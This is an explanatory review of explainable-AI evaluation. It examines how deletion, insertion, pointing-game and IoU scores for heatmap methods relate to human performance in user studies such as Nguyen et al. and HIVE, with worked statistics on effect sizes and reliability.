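# Effect sizes in explanation metrics: can small score differences between explainable AI methods change human performance?

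## What do explanation metrics score, and what do user studies measure?

Explainable AI is machine learning research that aims to show people why a model produced a particular output. Most current models are too large for anyone to find the reason by examining their internals, so researchers have built explanation methods. These take a model and one of its outputs and return something a person can inspect, such as a coloured overlay on a photograph. Researchers usually rank these methods by computed scores. User studies, which measure how well people perform when they work with the explanations, cost more and are much rarer.

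Metric scores often don't match the results of user studies. The top-ranked methods tend to have similar scores. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) compared several methods on whether the hottest point of a heatmap falls on the right object, and for one model and dataset the best three scored 90.6%, 89.2% and 88.9%. Gaps of that size decide which method a paper presents as better. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) measured how accurately people who saw such heatmaps could judge whether an image classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Participants who saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, were right 72.6% of the time, and those who saw heatmaps from Extremal Perturbation were right 73.9% of the time. A third group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and uses no information about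 the classifier, and they were right 72.1% of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Explanation quality may matter little to people doing this task. The heatmaps may also have been too similar for the better one to help anyone, or thirty-odd users per group may have been too few to detect a real benefit. To choose between these possibilities, we need to know what the scores measure and what the participants had to do.

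### A heatmap, and three ways to evaluate it

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For images, the usual display is a heatmap. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a standard classifier, ResNet50, also detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training pictures.

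Their method, RISE, produces such a map by trial and error. It covers random parts of the photograph, 8,000 times over for this model, and records the model's confidence each time. A pixel's importance is the average confidence over the versions in which that pixel stayed visible:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\right]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M$ is a random mask, $f$ is the model's score for the class and $\lambda$ is the pixel. Grad-CAM instead uses the activations and gradients in the model's last convolutional layer. LIME, another common method, hides segments of the image and fits a simple linear model to the results. These methods give different heatmaps for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to compare them.

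Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of doing so into three kinds:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation also uses people, often lay people, but on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses no people. A formula stands in for explanation quality.

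Scores of the last kind are functional metrics. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of models, and they left open which formulas are good stand-ins for which applications. The metrics came into wide use although that question remained open. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explainable AI in computer vision, still lists pixel deletion, pixel insertion and overlap with the object among the standard measures.

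### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion are meant to measure faithfulness (also called correctness or fidelity), which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both metrics in their present form. Computing the deletion score takes four steps.

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Black out the top-ranked pixels, and record the model's score for the class it originally predicted.
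3. Black out the next batch and record again, until nothing is left.
4. Plot the model's score against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

With $n$ batches and $h_k$ the model's score after batch $k$, the area by the trapezoid rule is

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

A lower score is better because removing what the model relied on should make its confidence fall sharply early on. In a hypothetical example, a picture is cut into four patches, and two heatmaps agree on which two patches matter most but disagree on their order.

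| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.29 |

From the second removal on, the two damaged pictures are identical, so the whole gap of 0.05 comes from swapping two patches.

Insertion does the reverse, starting from a blurred copy of the picture and restoring pixels in order of importance. The insertion score is the area under the rising curve of the model's scores, so higher is better. If the model's score is 0.1 on the blurred copy and rises to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 as heatmap A's patches are restored, the insertion score is 0.70. If heatmap B's first patch raises the model's score only to 0.4 and the later values are the same, the insertion score is 0.65.

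Both metrics rest on the doubtful assumption that a model's behaviour on a damaged picture tells us what it did with the intact one. A classifier's training data contains no half-blackened photographs, and Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, found that with 40% of a picture masked, the model's internal representation of it was already far from those of ordinary pictures. Similarly, Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred picture because the classifier may mistake an oval region restored on a plain grey canvas for a balloon.

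Faithfulness metrics can also favour methods that remove pixels in the same way internally, a criticism that Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeat in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. This applies directly to RISE, which dims pixels towards black to build its heatmaps, because the deletion metric grades those heatmaps by blacking out pixels. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion also favours sharply concentrated heatmaps, while insertion favours spread-out ones, so the two metrics can rank the same methods differently.

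Finally, the deletion and insertion metrics use only a heatmap's ranking of the pixels. Gomez and colleagues rescaled the values of one heatmap to shrink the hot area without changing the order of the pixels. The resulting maps looked quite different but had identical scores.

### The pointing game and intersection over union

Localisation scores compare a heatmap with a region that someone has marked in advance, usually a box around the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the hottest point of the map. If that point lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it, the map scores a hit.

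$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

If a method hits the dog in 17 of 20 pictures, it scores 85% for dogs, and its final score is the average over object categories. Even a method that ignores the content of the picture can score well above zero, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC07, a standard dataset. One of the attribution methods they tested scored 68.1% there with one of the models. On a subset of harder pictures, with small objects and distractors, always pointing at the centre scored 42.6%.

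Intersection over union (IoU) takes in the whole hot region. A threshold first turns the heatmap into a yes-or-no mask $H$, and the score compares this with the marked box $B$:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap B|}{|H\cup B|}$$

Suppose the marked box covers 10,000 pixels and the hot region covers 8,000, of which 6,000 lie inside the box. The union is 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is exactly 0.50. Many papers count a heatmap as correct if the tightest box around its hot region has an IoU above 0.5 with the marked box. This cutoff comes from object localisation, where *OverFeat* (2013) describes it as the PASCAL criterion. Under this rule, a trivial shift can change the result. If the hot region in the example were itself a box, moving 100 more of its pixels inside the marked box would raise the IoU to 0.51, and the heatmap would count as correct. The result also depends on the threshold that defines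 "hot", which Nguyen and colleagues tuned separately for each method.

Even these two localisation scores measure different things. Zhang and colleagues tested a plain version of their method and a contrastive version designed to highlight what distinguishes one class from the rest. With the same type of model, the contrastive version scored higher in the pointing game on VOC07, at 85.1% against 79.3%. It did far worse on a box-overlap test with ImageNet pictures, with an error rate of 57.0% against 38.7%, because it usually highlighted only the most distinctive part of the object.

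### Why a faithful heatmap can miss the object

Every localisation score assumes that the model relies on the object. If it does not, a faithful heatmap will score badly. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road, a heatmap that highlights the road is faithful to the model but gets a lower overlap score. Colin and colleagues used a classifier that did distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. A user of that classifier needs a heatmap that highlights the snow, but the pointing game would score it as a miss.

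Conversely, the eye-catching-object program in the study by Nguyen and colleagues can cover the object neatly while containing no information about the classifier. Localisation and faithfulness are therefore different properties, and a difference between methods on one is little evidence of a difference on the other unless there is independent reason to think that the model uses the marked region. Researchers sometimes provide such a reason by generating artificial data in which they know which part determines the class. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such data in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to create explanations with graded levels of correctness.

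### What participants do

User studies have their own variety of measures, and "no difference between methods" can mean several things depending on which one the researchers chose.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Their accuracy serves as a measure of how well they understand the model. Colin and colleagues first trained participants on pictures shown with the model's decision and a heatmap, then tested them on new pictures with the heatmaps hidden. They hid them because a heatmap can give away the answer, and a method that leaks the prediction would then look perfect. They scored each method by the ratio

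$$\text{Utility}_K=\frac{\text{accuracy after training on } K \text{ examples with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after the same training without them}}$$

In the last session of the husky and wolf task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model correctly 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for people without explanations, a ratio of 1.34. Baer and colleagues kept the heatmap on screen during the test. Their heatmaps marked where the decisive feature was but not which of two forms it took, so participants still had to read the data underneath. The first design tests whether people can apply a learned rule to new cases, while the second tests the slightly different ability to use an explanation in front of them.

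Human-AI team accuracy is the share of decisions people get right when they see the AI's output, with or without an explanation. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, each user saw a picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and most groups also saw a heatmap or example pictures. Users then answered yes or no to whether the label was right. Their answers were scored against what the picture actually showed, so a user who recognises the animal can answer correctly without looking at the heatmap.

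Explanations can improve users' understanding of an AI without improving team accuracy, or the reverse. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and separated tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, from tasks about the image, such as classifying it. Benefits were more common in tasks about the AI, where they appeared mostly when the AI was wrong. In tasks about the image, they appeared only when the AI was right. I would therefore be wary of treating a null result on team accuracy as evidence about understanding, or a null result on understanding as evidence about team accuracy.

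Many studies also ask people whether they are satisfied, trust the system, or feel they understand it, but these self-reported ratings don't measure performance. Baer and colleagues found that five such ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) and weakly with forward simulation accuracy (at most 0.24). Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods with 166 participants and got different results from each kind of evaluation. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods, Grad-CAM improved people's ability to judge the classifier the most, and Guided Backpropagation had the best functional scores.

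### From a score gap to a detected difference

A score gap is the difference between two methods on a functional metric. For it to appear as a difference in a user study, four things have to hold:

1. The gap reflects a real difference between the methods, and not noise in the metric.
2. The difference is visible in the explanations.
3. What people see changes what they learn or decide.
4. The study is sensitive enough to pick up the change.

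Small score differences between explanation methods could well be noise. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports ImageNet insertion scores of 0.50 and 0.40 for two methods, each with a standard deviation of 0.26.

People may not be able to see a difference that a metric scores. Heatmaps A and B above differed by 0.05 in deletion score, about three times the published gap between RISE and Grad-CAM on ResNet50, which is about 0.016 averaged over many pictures. Yet a person looking at A and B would see the same two hot patches, one a little hotter than the other. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) sensibly suggests that user studies should check whether a flaw in a heatmap is noticeable at all.

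Even a difference that users can see may not affect their performance. Baer and colleagues point out that it may fall in a part of the explanation that users ignore, or that people may tolerate errors up to some threshold before they start making mistakes. Users can also rely on what they already know when an explanation is bad. Nguyen and colleagues found that users were often right about pictures whose heatmaps barely overlapped the object, with an IoU between 0 and 0.2.

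The last factor is the design of the study itself. People can answer yes-or-no questions correctly by luck, and *Debiased-CAM* names such insensitive questions as a possible cause of earlier null results. Its own experiments asked people how likely each of several labels was. The number of participants matters at least as much, and explaining its effect requires three statistical terms.

An effect size is the magnitude of a difference, in raw units such as percentage points or in standardised units. Cohen's d, a standardised effect size, is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Extremal Perturbation users were on average 1.3 percentage points more accurate than Grad-CAM users. Individual accuracies had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so d was about 0.17. Statistical power is the probability that a study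 detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly an advantage can shrink. Suppose method A's heatmaps look noticeably better than method B's in one picture out of five, and this changes the user's answer in a quarter of those pictures, or five out of every hundred overall. If four of those five changes are improvements and one is a new mistake, team accuracy rises by three points. With a standard deviation of 8 points and 30 users per method, a two-sided test at the 5% level would miss that improvement about seven times in ten.

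## How large and how reliable are the score gaps between explanation methods?

The gaps between neighbouring methods in a ranking are usually small, even on the metric's own scale. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) scored nine attribution methods, one of them in two versions, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture in square patches. Their summary score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

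To judge a gap on this score, we need to know what a useless heatmap and the best possible one would score. A random ordering of the pixels should score about zero. Schinagl and colleagues replace missing pixels in the same way for both metrics, so removing a random 30% of the pixels produces the same kind of picture as restoring a random 70%, and the two areas cancel out. The best possible score is harder to determine, but their own method, AHA, gives a good idea of it. AHA is a neural network that they trained to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores, and it can improve each heatmap further with a few optimisation steps on that picture. It scored 0.527 with three such steps, and more steps helped only a little.

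| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.527 | 100% |
| TIS | 0.496 | 94% |
| AHA | 0.473 | 90% |
| MDA | 0.456 | 86% |
| Bidirectional Attention | 0.436 | 83% |
| Transition Attention | 0.418 | 79% |
| LeGrad | 0.400 | 76% |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.369 | 70% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 40% |

The median gap between neighbouring scores in this table is 0.02, about 4% of the difference between the random and best scores. Only Grad-CAM's score differs clearly from the rest, and Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, a different type of classifier.

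Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, tested nine methods on four classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet50, the scores ran from 0.389 to 0.607, with a median gap of 0.03 between methods adjacent in the ranking. The top method, Ra-NEM, is a network that its developers trained on these metrics, and it scored 0.039 higher than RISE. We can't assume that a random ordering scores zero, because the deletion half of the score blacks out pixels while the insertion half starts from a blurred picture. The simplest remedy is to include a random ordering in the benchmark, as *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) does. Two established methods in that benchmark, SHAP and MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than the random ordering.

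### Why a tiny gap can be highly significant

Suppose method A scores 0.01 higher than method B on average over 5,000 pictures, and the difference between them on single pictures has a standard deviation of 0.15. The usual test divides the average gap by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{0.01}{0.15/\sqrt{5000}}\approx 4.7$$

If the methods were equally good on average, a value this extreme would occur about once in 400,000 comparisons. Yet if the differences follow a normal distribution, A gets the better score on only 53% of the pictures. It scores higher by more than 0.1 on 27% of them and lower by more than 0.1 on 23%. In a user study with 30 pictures, A would score higher on about 16 and B on about 14.

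The z-value grows with the number of pictures, whereas A's share of wins depends only on the size of the gap relative to the spread. With the same standard deviation of 0.15:

| Average gap | z with 5,000 pictures | Pictures on which the better method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 53% |
| 0.02 | 9.4 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 63% |
| 0.10 | 47 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 94 | 91% |

With 50,000 pictures, a gap of 0.0013 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Schinagl and colleagues report averages without the spread across pictures, so readers cannot work out how often the leading method scores better on individual pictures.

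Two results with similar test statistics can therefore differ greatly in how often the better method wins. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares an attribution-based ordering with a random one on 30 sales series. In the deletion test, the attribution-based ordering did better by 0.217 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24, which gives a t-value of 4.95. That is close to the 4.7 above, but here the attribution-based ordering would win on about 82% of the series, again assuming normally distributed differences.

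A larger gap can be less statistically significant than a smaller one. In the benchmark by Møller and colleagues, Ra-NEM led the runner-up by 0.028 with the ConvNeXt classifier and by 0.050 with a vision transformer. Only the smaller lead was significant at the 0.001 level, presumably because the differences varied more from picture to picture with the vision transformer.

A p-value of this kind indicates whether the average gap would probably persist on more pictures from the same source, but not whether it would persist with another classifier or another version of the metric, or whether a person would notice it.

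### How consistent the metrics are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that researchers computed faithfulness metrics inconsistently. For example, researchers differed in what they replaced removed pixels with, and mostly didn't explain their choice. Tomsett and colleagues tried two of these replacements, the dataset's average colour and random colours, on a small classifier and 10,000 tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the classifier.

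When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient × input scored best if they filled the gaps with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the least important pixels first. If a heatmap is good, this should leave the classifier's confidence nearly unchanged. The reverse test also reversed the ranking, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scoring best and gradient × input last.

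To put a number on such disagreements, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed measures of reliability from psychological testing, where researchers check whether several raters agree about the same people. They treated each picture as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest alpha for any version of the metrics was 0.48, and 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

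These numbers are easier to interpret with only two methods. If A beats B on a share $p$ of the pictures, two randomly chosen pictures disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, against one half by chance, so

$$\alpha=1-4p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2$$

An alpha of 0.65 then means that the better method wins on about 90% of the pictures, and an alpha of 0.48 means about 85%. The example above, where one method won on 53% of pictures, would have an alpha of about 0.003. So there can be a real difference on average even when alpha is low. An average difference may be enough for a developer choosing one method for thousands of pictures, but it's little help to a user deciding whether to rely on the heatmap for the next one.

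Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different methods do well on the same pictures. The average correlation between two methods' scores was between 0.13 and 0.67, depending on the metric. Given these correlations, the standard deviation of 0.15 in the example looks too low. If each method's scores have a standard deviation $s$ and the two methods correlate at $r$, the differences have a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. The ImageNet insertion scores from the previous section had an $s$ of 0.26. With an $r$ of 0.6, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.23, and a method with an average lead of 0.01 would score higher on 52% of the pictures.

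Finally, Tomsett and colleagues compared the metrics with one another. One metric changes a single pixel at a time and checks whether the heatmap's values match the resulting changes in confidence. Its correlation with the most-important-first test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. For SHAP, pictures that scored well when the most important pixels went first tended to score badly when the least important went first, even though both tests are meant to measure faithfulness. The correlation between the two drops in confidence was 0.77. However, the study used a single small classifier, and they presented their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

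Some later results show higher reliability. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the target class, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on those two. With ResNet50, alpha for this localisation score was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. With a smaller network, VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. Reliability therefore has to be checked for each classifier and dataset. A reliable score can still be a poor measure of an explanation. Fresz and colleagues point out that a heatmap with a single hot pixel in a target-class photograph would get a perfect score. Definitions also still differ, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several "inequivalent" ways of measuring faithfulness.

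Psychologists also test whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. Tomsett and colleagues left this test out because their methods always produced the same heatmap for the same model and picture, but it matters for methods that developers have to train. Møller and colleagues retrained Ra-NEM five times with identical settings, and its score on ResNet50 ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, below the 0.607 in their main comparison. Using the five-run average of 0.591 reduces Ra-NEM's lead over RISE from 0.039 to 0.023. Retraining alone can therefore change a score by as much as the typical gap between neighbouring methods.

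### Choices that reverse a ranking

Changing the classifier can reverse even large gaps. In the benchmark by Møller and colleagues, RISE beat Integrated Gradients by 0.17 on ResNet50 and 0.22 on VGG16, but lost by 0.08 on ConvNeXt and 0.12 on the vision transformer. They suggest that RISE's smooth, rounded heatmaps suit some convolutional networks better than networks that split the image into patches. That would be a real difference between the methods, but RISE is not more faithful than Integrated Gradients on every classifier.

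Other reversals come from the metric alone. Schinagl and colleagues scored the same heatmaps with black, grey and blurred replacements for the missing pixels. For the same pictures and a second vision transformer, MDA beat AHA by 0.015 with black pixels but lost by 0.056 with blurred ones.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using 11 different replacements for the deleted pixels, which they call baselines. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from one baseline to the next. They also showed that the problem arises even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results.

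Suppose a model takes two pixels as input and outputs $x_1+3x_2$, and in one picture $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.2$. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the output by 0.9, and blacking out the second lowers it by 0.6, so a heatmap that ranks the first pixel higher gets the best deletion score. If we add random noise to a pixel instead, the pixel's original value doesn't affect how much the output changes. The same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to the second pixel as when added to the first.

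In a linear model, the best order for deleting pixels depends on weight times value with a black baseline and on the weight alone with added noise. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and RISE all rank pixels by weight times value, so they are optimal with black pixels. Picard and colleagues conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad, which return the weights, are optimal with noise. Their proof seems to contain a sign error. Their noise is always positive, so it raises the output when added to pixels with positive weights, and the lowest deletion score comes from the reverse order. Even with this correction, no single order is best for both baselines.

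Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50, but only because about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the picture was still far from anything the classifier had seen in training. The score therefore mostly reflects how quickly a heatmap gets the classifier out of this unusual state, which may have little to do with how the classifier handles the intact picture.

Picard and colleagues found that rankings still changed with the baseline when they subtracted deletion from insertion, a remedy other researchers had proposed. Møller and colleagues found that, with ConvNeXt, RISE beat Integrated Gradients when they used the same baseline for both halves of the score, whether noise, black pixels or blurring. But Integrated Gradients won by 0.08 in their main comparison, which used black pixels for deletion and blurring for insertion.

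The choice of pictures and other test settings can matter as well. On the full set of 50,000 photographs, TIS beat MDA by 0.04. Schinagl and colleagues then repeated the comparison under the MDA developers' protocol, which uses 5,000 photographs that the classifier labels confidently, black pixels for deletion and a blur adapted to each picture for insertion. This time MDA beat TIS by 0.06. Grad-CAM trailed Integrated Gradients by 0.156 on the full set but by only 0.022 under this protocol. Several settings changed at once, so we can't tell which one was responsible, but the results show that a paper's choice of protocol can affect scores by more than the gaps it reports.

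### Same score, different heatmap, and the reverse

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels. Suppose four regions have the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Cubing them gives 0.73, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.01, which leaves the ranking and therefore both scores unchanged. But the original heatmap shows a broad warm area and the cubed one shows a single bright spot, so a user might well draw different conclusions from them, for example about whether the background played a part.

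Metrics that use the heatmap's values, and not just the ranking of its pixels, can favour a different method. On the 5,000 photographs above, AHA beat MDA by 0.09 on insertion minus deletion but lost by 0.03 on a variant that also weighs the size of the values. Gomez and colleagues compared six methods on bird photographs with a ResNet50. RISE came fourth on deletion and fifth on insertion, but its values correlated best with the drop in the classifier's confidence when a region was removed (0.57, against 0.31 to 0.36 for the other methods). If users read the colours as amounts, which is easy to do with the usual colour scale, this correlation could matter more to them than the ranking of the pixels.

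Heatmaps that look alike can also have different scores, as A and B did in the previous section. Suppose two heatmaps have the same hot region covering a fifth of the picture, and all other values are between 0 and 0.05. On a normal colour scale, the rest of the picture is a uniform blue in both, but the order of those blue pixels determines the last 80% of the steps in the insertion test. If the classifier's average confidence during these steps is 0.80 with one heatmap and 0.75 with the other, the insertion scores of these identical-looking heatmaps differ by 0.04, which is twice the median gap in the benchmark by Schinagl and colleagues.

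The same heatmaps can also get different scores depending on the replacement pixels. With the second vision transformer, AHA scored 0.375 with black pixels and 0.465 with blurred ones. If two papers used different replacement pixels, a difference of 0.09 between their scores may therefore reflect nothing that a user could see.

The edge detector in the study by Tomsett and colleagues is a more worrying case because its maps look similar to those of several real attribution methods but contain no information about the classifier. People could easily miss this important difference, but the scores did differ, and the edge detector came last on the single-pixel test.

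Some score gaps are probably visible. AHA's three extra optimisation steps raised its score by 0.054, and in Schinagl and colleagues' printed examples, which use five steps, the heatmaps become sharper and the background fades. But these are selected examples, and nobody asked participants whether they could tell the two versions apart. Such a test would be cheap and would show which score gaps could affect what users do.

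## Do localisation scores predict how well people work with an AI?

In the most direct test, Nguyen and colleagues measured the accuracy of human-AI teams with several kinds of explanation, then checked whether users did better on pictures whose heatmaps had higher localisation scores. They found weak correlations at best and urged researchers to rethink the metrics. But only about two people per method judged each picture, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

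### How the study worked

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 lay users online, 161 for ImageNet photographs and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds that most people struggle to tell apart. The classifier was a ResNet-34 that labels about 73% of ImageNet pictures correctly. All users saw its label and confidence score, and each user worked with one of five displays throughout:

- the confidence score with no explanation
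- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, which marks a small set of pixels chosen to make the classifier as confident as possible
- a salient-object map, from the program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier
- nearest neighbours, which are the three training pictures with the predicted label that look most similar to the classifier

Each user answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 yes-or-no questions about whether the label was right. Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three typical examples. Ten of the 40 questions were attention checks with obvious answers. Nguyen and colleagues excluded ImageNet users who got any of these wrong and Dogs users who got more than two wrong. This left 30 to 35 users per display and 30 scored answers per user.

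They used 450 pictures for each dataset. The classifier had labelled 150 correctly and 150 incorrectly, and the other 150 were adversarial, meaning that tiny changes to the pixels had made the classifier mislabel them. The label was wrong for two thirds of the pictures, so a user who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%.

### Accuracy with each explanation

| Display | ImageNet mean (%) | ImageNet SD | Dogs mean (%) | Dogs SD |
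|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 8.25 | 61.71 | 11.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 8.11 | 60.56 | 9.27 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 6.88 | 56.67 | 10.57 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 7.63 | 61.67 | 10.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 5.86 | 57.20 | 10.58 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM users beat the confidence-only group by 0.14 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer in 700. Users shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the salient-object map. In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the nearest-neighbour group also did better than the Grad-CAM group (76.7% against 68.0%), but each group had only five or six people.

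On Dogs, every group scored below 67%, which a user could get by always answering "no". Users shown Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than users who saw only the confidence score, so these explanations seem to have hurt their performance.

The heatmaps lowered accuracy by making people more willing to accept the label. On unaltered dog pictures, Extremal Perturbation users accepted 73% of the labels, against 67% in the confidence-only group. Their accuracy was 4 points higher than that group's when the label was right (79% against 75%) but 10 points lower when it was wrong (32% against 42%). Nguyen and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the dog's whole face, which looked convincing even if the breed was wrong. The salient-object map covered the whole body, or sometimes something irrelevant, and its users rejected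 labels more often than any other group. Because most labels in the test were wrong, a poor heatmap that made people suspicious helped them.

The ranking on Dogs depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on the unaltered pictures in their natural proportions, where the classifier labels 71% of dog pictures correctly with high confidence. On this estimate, nearest neighbours went from second worst to best, at 82.9%. The confidence-only and heatmap groups all scored below the 81.1% that would come from accepting every label above a confidence threshold with no human involved.

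With the same reweighting on ImageNet, the best heatmap group reached 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for confidence only and 80.8% for the threshold rule. All three kinds of heatmap, including the salient-object map, beat the threshold rule by about six to eight points. The salient-object map uses no information about the classifier, which means much of any advantage the heatmaps gave on ordinary pictures didn't depend on such information.

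### The correlations with localisation

To compare these results with localisation scores, Nguyen and colleagues used the 150 pictures in each dataset that the classifier had labelled correctly. They left out the mislabelled ones because the marked boxes show only the true object, not the one the classifier wrongly identified. For each heatmap, they computed the IoU and recorded whether the IoU of the tightest box was above 0.5 and whether the heatmap scored a hit in the pointing game. They then correlated each score with the share of users who had judged the picture correctly.

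| Heatmaps | IoU | IoU above 0.5 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM on Dogs, and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rose with the score in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that good localisation does not necessarily make a heatmap more useful for deciding whether a label is right.

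However, the correlations only compare pictures within a single method. A developer choosing between methods wants to know whether the one with the higher average score leads to better decisions. The study includes two attribution methods, so it allows only one such comparison on each dataset.

The pictures also differ in difficulty, which confounds the comparison. A large, clearly visible object is easy for a person to recognise and probably easy for a heatmap to cover. This could produce a positive correlation even if nobody looked at the heatmap, so the 0.22 correlation for Grad-CAM may overstate its effect on users.

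Finally, the correct answer was "yes" for all 150 pictures, so accuracy on them is the rate at which people accepted the label. A positive correlation would show that well-placed heatmaps make people more willing to accept correct labels, but this isn't much use if the heatmaps also make people more willing to accept wrong ones.

### Well-placed heatmaps for wrong labels

Heatmaps are probably often well placed even when the label is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 user studies with 50 participants each, some of which used Grad-CAM. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its heatmap and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. For ImageNet pictures, they believed 71% of the correct predictions and 55% of the incorrect ones.

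In another task, participants saw four heatmaps for the same picture, each for a different class, and had to pick the one for the correct class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people could not rely on what they already knew. When the classifier was right, participants picked the correct heatmap 51% of the time on ImageNet and 71% on bird photographs, where guessing would give 25%. When the classifier was wrong, they did little better than guessing (30% and 26%).

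Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between a heatmap's localisation scores and participants' confidence in the prediction, and no meaningful relationship with their choices between the four heatmaps. The supplementary material for *HIVE* suggests a reason for the result on choices, which is that the four heatmaps may have been about equally well placed. Average scores for Grad-CAM on pictures that the classifier labelled correctly support this for ImageNet:

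| Dataset and score | Heatmap for the correct class | Heatmap for the runner-up class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, pointing game | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Birds, pointing game | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Birds, IoU | 0.38 | 0.24 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM covers the main object about equally well whichever of the two classes it is explaining. So a user can't tell a right label from a wrong one by how well the heatmap fits the object, and a better fit would not change that.

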